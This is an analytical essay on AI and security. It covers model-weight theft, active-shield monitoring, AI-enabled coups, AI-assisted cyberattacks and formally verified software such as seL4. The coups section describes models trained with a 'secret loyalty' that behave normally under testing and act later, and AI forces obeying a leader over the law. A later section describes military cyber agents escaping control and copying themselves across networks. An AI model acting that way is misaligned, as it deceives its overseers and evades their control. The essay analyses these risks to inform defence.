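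In this case, ordinary security against thieves also protects a limit on users. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how to provide that security. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company that one of them runs. They also described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and some insiders. Level 5 should plausibly stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions", according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements.

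The leading companies are well short of level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully" at level 3, far below what they would need against China.

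According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The lack of access is a reason to doubt the exact level, but less reason to doubt the main finding, because in August Anthropic itself had described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no leading developer could stop such attackers.

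Better protection would slow the companies down. Rosen says they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. A company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, so Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require more protection.

A rule for the whole industry would also cover the company with the weakest security. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. If four companies cut their own risk to 1 percent and the fifth stays at 10 percent, the chance is still about 14 percent.

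Rivals can also gain a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reported in September that three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models. The copy may be weaker than the original, but its owner decides what safeguards it has. Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some techniques, and it lists 44 ways to obtain them.

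Models with openly released weights limit the argument further. Anyone can download them, so there is nothing to steal, and anyone with the skill can remove their safeguards. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, sets them aside as "a whole other situation". If open models matched a closed model's dangerous abilities nine months after its release, even perfect security for the closed model would keep those abilities from the public for nine months at most. Defenders could use that time to repair software or prepare for new weapons, but no company could extend it by improving its own security.

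### Active shields

Locks and safeguards apply to particular products, and someone who wants a machine without them can build one. The Foresight writers' answer to this is the *active shield*, the automated monitoring network that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed for arms control. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Sensors collect data about equipment that could make or serve as weapons, and keep the data encrypted.
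2. Software checks the data against agreed criteria and reveals something to people only when it meets them.
3. If the software detects a prohibited activity, machines intervene to stop it.
4. If one part of the network breaks the rules, the other parts combine to overpower it.

The Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats compares the second step to a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives. The handler learns only whether a bag contains a bomb. Different countries or organisations would own different parts of the network, which the chapter calls a "mutually suspicious" system. Dividing ownership is meant to bind the owners too, because no owner would be stronger than all the others together.

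That protection depends entirely on secure software. Suppose that five countries each run one part of the shield, that an intruder needs three parts to overpower the rest, and that each part has a 10 percent chance of being open to takeover. If the parts fail independently, the intruder's chance is less than 1 percent. If all five run the same code with the same flaw, it is 10 percent, and the intruder could take over every machine in the shield. The Foresight paper proposes an open design that all parties can inspect, so that they have reason to trust it. But five countries that adopt one design also share its flaws, so they would need either separately written versions or code with hardly any flaws.

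Even secure, flawless software can act wrongly if its sensors supply false data. The Foresight chapter calls this the *oracle problem* and leaves it unsolved. Accidental false alarms would matter too. If the shield watched 100 million workshops and laboratories, and each had a one in a million chance of a false alarm per day, machines would move against 100 innocent sites every day.

The transition is another obstacle, because a country that deployed a shield alone would have a network able to overpower any opponent, giving its rivals a reason to attack before it was ready. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if its rival deploys first and 20 if it attacks now. It does better to attack as soon as it thinks the chance of the rival deploying first is above 20 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, and knowing this makes both more afraid. Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian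 Trap", in which fear alone can start a war that nobody wants. They propose that all the countries deploy at the same moment, but admit they have no simple answer to the danger that one might cheat.

Critics of surveillance also object, and the Foresight authors largely agree, that monitoring for engineered diseases or future nanotechnological weapons might require sensors in homes, because people could make these weapons in small rooms with ordinary equipment. Monitoring nuclear materials intrudes on few people, because hardly anyone has a private reason to handle uranium. Encryption would protect privacy only if the network's owners could not get around it. Other monitors could detect a monitor attacking someone, but they might not detect it secretly passing data to its owner.

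ThinThread, a prototype at the U.S. National Security Agency, would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and later used a system without those protections. Better engineering would not have prevented this, because the agency owned the system and could choose to leave the protections out.

The Foresight paper describes a "great fear" that a shield would be "a permanent military takeover". It still argues for trying to build one, on the grounds that automated surveillance and enforcement are coming anyway and that a version with internal controls is better than one without. This argument depends on the prediction being right. If democracies can still refuse such systems, building a shield would create the danger it is supposed to contain.

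A more practical proposal for the near term is that every automated machine that can kill should carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera, and that its owner should have to publish the footage after a delay. Even a twenty-year delay would be acceptable at first, with the aim of shortening it later. Commanders who expect publication have a reason to avoid a massacre, even though a recorder cannot stop one, provided that they can't alter the recording.

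### AI-run forces and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) attributes the danger of authorised misuse to a country's own leaders and AI companies. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to keep the state running, and enough of the public to go on working. Any of these groups can defeat a coup by refusing. If AI systems could fight, administer and plan as well as people, a small group could seize power without most of these people.

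Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the institution or the law. Someone could also train a *secret loyalty* into a system, which would behave normally through testing and deployment and later act on that loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

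An AI-run army that helps a president to cancel an election is clearly authorised misuse. A secret loyalty is harder to classify. It is a form of hijacking, because the owner has not authorised it, but the hijacker may be the supplier, who took control before delivering the system. In that case nobody breaks in, so ordinary defences against intruders would not detect it.

Their proposed safeguards combine technical limits with a division of power:

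- Developers would write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, and independent teams would test whether the models follow them.
- Auditors would examine models, training data and training code for secret loyalties.
- Strong security would prevent insiders and intruders from planting such loyalties or using versions of a model without safeguards.
- Developers would share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power.
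- Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Sharing capabilities conflicts to some extent with protecting model weights. A company that secured its weights perfectly would keep out thieves, but its own leaders would have sole control of capabilities nobody else could match. Davidson and colleagues therefore want other parties to be able to use the capabilities, which need not mean giving them the weights. Each additional party still creates another way for the capabilities to leak or be misused.

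The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup needs. Armies do not have this yet, and most attack drones in Ukraine still need pilots. It also depends on the president's opponents lacking AI of similar quality, since they could otherwise use it too. Neither condition has to hold everywhere, because a coup requires superior force in one capital for a few days, which is much easier to achieve than automating a whole army.

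Rules against coups are also hardest to apply when they matter most. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful commander. If an AI-run force obeys neither, the country is left undefended, but if it picks a side, it decides the election. Human officers face the same choice, but they make it separately and can change their minds in response to court rulings and demonstrations. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all act the same way at once.

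### Who holds the keys

A lock that restricts an owner gives power to whoever can open it. Allied forces could not use the bombs at their own bases without American codes, and DJI's staff decided whether firefighters could fly their drones. One way to limit this power is to divide the key among several holders who must agree to open the lock.

Suppose each key holder has a 30 percent chance of being dead or out of contact when a legitimate order is needed in a war. Suppose also that each has a 1 percent chance per year of agreeing to a wrongful use, and that the holders act independently.

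| Who must agree | Chance that a legitimate order gets through | Chance per year of wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 70% | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | About 1 in 20 |
| Any two of five | 97% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All five | 17% | 1 in 10 billion |

Dividing a key among five holders and requiring any two of them to use it is both more reliable and safer than relying on one holder, so it can ease the conflict between "always" and "never". The benefit depends on the holders' independence, because five holders whom a president can dismiss are little better than one. A court, a legislature or a foreign government would be more independent, but could also use its key as a bargaining tool. If all five had to agree, any one of them could demand concessions in the middle of an invasion.

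Outsiders would also need to know that the rule was in force. Remote attestation could help if they repeated it often enough, but it would not reveal other weapons the government had built in secret.

The most important key may be the one that signs software updates, because whoever holds it can change every other rule. If all the key holders must approve each update, an urgent repair may come too late, but a manufacturer that can issue updates alone can also remove the limits. Coptersafe charged hundreds of dollars to remove the no-fly limits from a single DJI drone, and in January 2025 DJI itself removed them from most of its American models with a free update.

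## Could AI-driven attacks on computers cause a catastrophe?

Most of a country would keep working if an attacker took over one company's cars or one army's drones. To bring down a whole society, the attacker would have to break into many kinds of system at once, such as power stations, banks, hospitals and telephone networks. The Foresight paper argues that existing software is weak enough for this, and offers an explanation for why it hasn't happened.

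### The scarce-attention argument

Copying an exploit costs almost nothing, but each kind of system has its own flaws, and skilled people have to find them and develop an exploit that works on that system. The cost of an attack therefore depends mainly on how many kinds of system it targets, however many victims use each kind. At $1 million per exploit, an attack on 1,000 kinds of system would cost about $1 billion. If AI cut the cost of each exploit to $1,000, the same attack would cost about $1 million.

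Some governments already have the means to launch such an attack. According to the Foresight paper, the people who could destroy civilisation this way do not want to, and mostly use their abilities to spy. With automation, attacks would no longer be limited by how much time skilled people have, and people with less restraint would have the experts' tools. The paper also describes a benefit of ransomware, the malware criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. It hits victims visibly and one at a time, which gives them a reason to replace weak systems while the rest of the world still works. This helps only if they replace those systems rather than just paying.

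The paper cites DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which it dates to 2018, as showing that machines could already find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. DARPA held the final in 2016, and the machines attacked programs written for the contest on a simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last in a hacking contest against human teams. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn that success in such narrow settings is a poor guide to performance on real networks. The contest showed that automated hacking was possible, but attackers still needed experts.

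The authors also say that the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes tools for managing networks, put corrupted software into 30,000 companies. About 33,000 customers had the affected product, but fewer than 18,000 installed the malicious update. The US government later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the hackers had then broken into. These figures fit the scarcity argument better than the authors' own. The hackers used well under 1 percent of the thousands of networks they could enter, perhaps because they lacked the staff, although spies also have reason to pick a few targets and stay hidden.

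### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate skills.

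Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits. It often turned a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a much-audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the belief that Mythos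 finds flaws better than other models "just not true".

Real attacks require many steps in a row. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One of the institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, Quinn reported that the tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

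AI has therefore reduced F, at least for attacks on weakly defended targets. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote that a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably at least a decade away. A year later, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws.

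### Twice as many known flaws

Researchers and companies record vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, where each receives a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. Despite his doubts about Mythos, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, called the increase "a new world".

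VulnCheck says the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. A steady share means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the number of recorded ones, from about 670 (1.4 percent of 48,150) to about 1,400 (1.4 percent of 100,222). The share is a rough measure, though. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate it because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws but not the number of exploited ones. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the flaws recorded this autumn.

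A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping research more than attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Defenders had early access to the strongest model, so their advantage may be temporary.

### Slow repairs and fast attacks

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November they were:

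| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported. Anthropic sent some of the reports without an outside check, and it says human review limits how fast it can report more.

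VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of them were added since September, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. The curl developers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one Anthropic scanner. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic says one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid security teams seem to be keeping up better than small projects.

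AI has eased the shortage of attention for people who look for software flaws, but not for the people who repair them. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on software written in JavaScript, a language used across the web. The group that issues CVE numbers (public identifiers for security flaws) for many of these projects stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October to give the volunteers a rest. No emergency occurred, but September was still the group's record month for published flaws.

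Attackers move quickly once a flaw is public. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that most exploited flaws come under attack within days. In November attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, within nine hours of its disclosure (Markovic, 2026). That same month attackers began exploiting new flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, in less than a day. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes more than 1,000 attacks on VulnCheck's decoy servers in 23 days. They came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers can launch many attacks.

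### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it comes close to a class break for the web. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts that many people expected attackers with AI to exploit them before sites were repaired, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

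By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This counts against the idea that any widespread flaw now leads directly to disaster, but it is weaker evidence about less publicised flaws, because few organisations will take a website offline for a flaw they haven't heard of. An intruder who got in unnoticed may also wait months before acting. By 27 October attackers were exploiting a flaw that affected Node.js, another common foundation for websites (Zorz, 2026).

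### Who gains when both sides automate?

Defenders have to deal with every usable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. A published repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Oesch and colleagues add that a strong defence costs more than an automated attack, so organisations with little money may fall behind even if large companies keep up.

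Defenders have advantages too. They can test software before releasing it, they usually know it better than an outsider does, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. They can also use AI to write machine-checked proofs that rule out whole classes of flaws.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the increase may help attackers at first and defenders later. When both search little for software flaws, more searching mostly turns up flaws the other side has missed, but once both search thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly every flaw an attacker could use.

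Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent chance q of finding any given one. If the defenders fix every flaw they find, the attackers have a usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))<sup>10</sup>. If only four in five of the repairs reach users in time, that probability becomes 1 − (1 − q(1 − 0.8q))<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker succeeds if all repairs arrive in time | Attacker succeeds if four in five do |
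|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Better searching for flaws eventually protects users in the middle column but hardly helps those in the last. In the last column, the attacker would still succeed 89 percent of the time even if both sides found every flaw. Slow repairs can therefore cancel the long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expected for defenders. Assuming that four in five machines get repaired is optimistic when a technician has to visit each one, since only 36 percent of Saflok hotel locks had been updated by the time of disclosure.

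The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep writing new code. Old, stable and much-studied programs such as curl may already be near the bottom of the table. Most software is probably nearer the top, where more searching by both sides worsens security before improving it.

### From outages to deaths

More successful cyberattacks would not necessarily cause mass deaths. The political scientist Thomas Rid has been the best-known critic of the assumption that they would. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), he argued that an act of war has to be violent, serve a purpose and be political, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, spying or subversion. His definition doesn't limit how much harm an attack could do, since sabotage that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe whatever it was called. His stronger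 point is that cyberattacks had caused hardly any violence, despite much alarm about them.

That record has since become worse, but the number of known deaths remains small. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test result, which contributed to a patient's death. Investigations of single deaths miss most of the harm, because many hospital patients are already gravely ill. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay therefore compared death rates in American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The full toll was higher, since they counted only Medicare patients,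 but it was far short of a mass killing.

Power outages caused by hackers have been brief. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The months of preparation point to a weakness in the scarce-attention argument. An attacker who wants to damage a power station needs to know how that station works, and finding software flaws faster doesn't provide this knowledge, although AI may help attackers gain it too.

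The Foresight paper predicts worse, and cites an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's of up to $1 trillion in damage from an attack on the American grid. Duettmann had cited the same study in 2017. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published it in 2015 as a test for insurers, and called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. In the main version of the scenario, malware damages 50 generators and 93 million people in the north-east lose power, at a cost of $243 billion. Only the most extreme version passes $1 trillion. Most customers in the scenario get their power back within weeks, while the Foresight paper predicts outages of months and arguably years.

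An attack could cause a long outage if it destroyed equipment that is hard to replace. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. Utilities have recently had to wait two years or more for some large transformers, and most keep few spares.

Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of how many people a long blackout kills. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the whole island lost power, and some homes waited almost a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths over about five months in a population of about 3.3 million, or 0.09 percent. At the same rate, about 84,000 of the 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario would die. The rate would have to be 12 times higher to reach a million deaths, which is part of Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe.

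The comparison with Puerto Rico could overstate or understate the harm from a cyberattack. Some of the deaths there came from floods, blocked roads and other storm damage, which a cyberattack would not cause. But Puerto Rico also received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, where infrastructure still worked. If an attack also stopped telephones, fuel deliveries and water pumps across a continent, nobody nearby could send help, and the starvation described in the Foresight paper would become more plausible. A catastrophe on that scale requires damage that is both widespread and lasting, which no cyberattack has yet caused.

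### An AI attacker that nobody controls

Dubber and Lazar describe one way to get both. They worry about military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks without human involvement. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI tools can already perform most stages of a cyberattack, and the main remaining task is to combine them into a reliable agent.
2. Governments would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because a threat to these gives them power over a rival.
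3. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy the agents before testing them properly.
4. An agent that escaped control could copy itself across the internet, and defenders would have to find every copy.

Unlike a tank, which stops when it runs out of fuel, a runaway program can keep running on other people's machines. Some governments might also build an agent to strike back automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership, much as Cold War planners discussed doing with nuclear weapons.

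Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that such agents would break down in unfamiliar conditions by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple pieces of malware that caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. Software can navigate computer networks more easily than a battlefield because networks follow written rules. But neither attack is known to have caused mass deaths, so the example supports the prediction of economic damage more than the prediction of a humanitarian disaster.

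Dubber and Lazar are less convincing on the size of the model. To the objection that the traffic a large AI model creates might reveal it, they reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection. But copying a model once is easier than running it for months on stolen processors, which are expensive and which their owners want to use. Dubber and Lazar accept that spreading one model over distant machines would slow it down, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent.

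They doubt that a ban would work, because a government can hide code far more easily than uranium. They recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls, and storing critical records on paper or offline. Ukraine's engineers could restore power in hours because they still had switches that worked by hand. These measures also limit the damage from criminals and faulty updates, so they are worth having even if the prediction is wrong.

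*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. On average, those who assessed AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave a 21 percent chance that these would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, or 12 percent if companies and governments took practical precautions. But the question also covered biological and other weapons, and the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, so the main Lloyd's scenario would qualify on cost alone. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the chance that a cyberattack will kill a million people.

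### Could cyberattacks replace war?

The 2017 Foresight workshop ended without agreement on whether easy cyberattacks would save lives by replacing bombing or would destabilise relations between rivals. Duettmann records an argument for such attacks in the race to build artificial general intelligence. A leading developer that feared being overtaken might hack the runner-up's systems and use the time gained to make its own AI safer.

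Rid made a broader case that cyberattacks reduce violence, because saboteurs can disable equipment without killing the people who operate it. The best example is Stuxnet, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. American officials reportedly hoped it would also persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Stuxnet may have helped delay an attack, but Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025. Russia used hacking alongside its 2022 invasion of Ukraine rather than as a substitute for it.

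Cheap attacks also tempt governments to attack more often. Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance each year of bombing a rival, and being able to hack the rival instead cuts this to 1 percent. If the country carries out ten cyberattacks a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war, they add about 1 percent to the yearly risk, which cancels the benefit. Nobody knows the real chance of escalation. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage, which suggests the chance is low for ordinary attacks.

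The risk of catastrophe is probably higher when a victim cannot tell who attacked or what the intruder plans to do next. Oesch and colleagues expect fast, secretive AI attacks to make governments more likely to retaliate on suspicion. They also expect AI to let smaller states carry out serious attacks, even if the leading powers keep an edge, which would increase the number of possible culprits. If a developer hacked a rival's AI laboratory, the rival might similarly mistake the intrusion for the start of a wider attack. An attacker can also badly misjudge the effects of an attack, as happened with NotPetya. Western governments blamed Russia's military for this malware, which first hit Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

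## Can software be made secure enough, and will it be adopted?

Instead of racing to find and repair flaws of a certain kind, a developer can prove that a program has none. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, while tests try only some of them. A program that reads just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

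### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney. A kernel has unrestricted access to the machine, so an attacker who takes it over controls everything else. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) says the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code and probably tens of thousands of bugs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines, because it does little more than keep programs apart and use object capabilities to control what each can reach. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it, as ordinary programs.

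The verification has four parts:

1. The researchers wrote a specification, in mathematical logic, of everything the kernel may do.
2. They translated the kernel's C code into the same logic and proved that it can do only what the specification allows.
3. Automatic tools prove that the compiled program matches the C code, so a faulty or malicious compiler cannot add anything unnoticed.
4. Further proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission, or from blocking each other's authorised use of the machine.

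The group completed the proof about the C code in 2009 and added the other proofs over the next few years. A program called a theorem prover checks every step. Heiser (2015) reported in *seL4* that light testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel, while verification found 460: 160 in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. The specification bugs show that people can make about as many mistakes in describing what a program should do as in writing it.

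Heiser lists three assumptions behind the proofs: that the hardware works as expected, that the specification means what its writers intended, and that the theorem prover is correct. The last is the least worrying, since a small part of the prover checks every proof and has already checked many others. Heiser (2025) also reports, in *It's Time For Secure Operating Systems*, that as of May 2025 nobody had verified the code that starts the kernel, or the kernel's operation on several processor cores at once. The second gap matters because nearly all phones and laptops have several cores.

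### What the proof cost

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent two person-years designing and writing seL4, 11 proving it correct and nine improving the tools. The proof and tools therefore took 20 person-years. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22, probably because it includes the design and writing.

Heiser, who helped create seL4, put its cost at $250 per line of code, compared with $100 for an ordinary kernel of the same family and $1,000 for a commercial kernel developed to conventional high-security standards. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a higher figure for seL4, $350, which is still much less than $1,000.

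The effort of verifying software rises with the square of the length of its specification. If a one-page specification takes one month to verify, a ten-page one takes 100 months, but ten separate one-page specifications take only ten months in total. Engineers therefore do better to verify many small parts, provided that something reliable, such as the seL4 kernel, keeps the parts separate.

Verification has not made seL4 slow. In a 2019 comparison that Heiser cites, sending a message from one program to another and back took 986 processor cycles on seL4, of which the hardware required 790. The same exchange took 2,717 cycles on Fiasco.OC, an unverified relative of seL4, and 8,157 on Google's Zircon.

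### Trials with a drone and a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, a DARPA programme called HACMS tested these methods on vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA hired professional hackers and gave them the documentation, the source code and six weeks to break in. At first they had no physical access to the vehicles, because the programme was mainly about remote attacks, which can hit many machines at once.

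Before the rebuild, the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. They broke into the helicopter within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*) and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*).

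The researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's software, mostly in a language that rules out common programming errors. They proved that the drone would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to get in.

For the next round the researchers deliberately added a weak part, a camera program running on ordinary Linux, and used seL4 to separate it from the rest. They gave the hackers full control of the Linux part, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The hackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but could not affect its flight.

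Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, rebuilt the helicopter's software in a similar way. In February 2017 it flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from its own camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls, while DARPA (2025) says two pilots were on board. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention and invited visitors to steal it, but they failed too, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

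A failed attack is evidence that a system is secure, but it cannot prove that no flaw exists. Suppose an engineer thinks a rebuilt drone has a 50 percent chance of having a serious flaw, and that hackers would find such a flaw 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or about 23 percent. The rest of the confidence has to come from the proofs. The Foresight paper makes the same point in seL4's favour, since proofs and attacks have different weaknesses and seL4 did well on both.

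The trials also had limits. The hackers reviewed only the rebuilt parts of each vehicle. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, protected only by its position behind the computer running seL4. The design could not prevent jamming.

Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one to crash the aircraft. HACMS therefore addressed hijacking but not misuse by authorised users. The researchers added a geofence that malicious software on board could not override, even if a disloyal mechanic or a camera supplier had planted it. This is a much stronger barrier than DJI's old no-fly zones, but the owner can still change the geofence's boundaries.

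### Cheaper measures for ordinary software

Few organisations can afford to rebuild all their software, so the helicopter's engineers worked in stages. They first moved all the old software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This step added no security, but it let them split the software up. They then put the camera and network software in separate compartments and rewrote the most critical parts last.

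Heiser cites research by his own group which found that moving most of the Linux kernel's work into separate programs would by itself have stopped 29 percent of the most severe known attacks on Linux completely and made another 55 percent less than critical.

Many serious flaws are *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. An attacker can often use such an error to run their own code. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, catches many of these errors in hardware. Each memory address a program holds has limits on how far it reaches, and the processor refuses to use forged addresses. Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory errors reported to the company in 2019.

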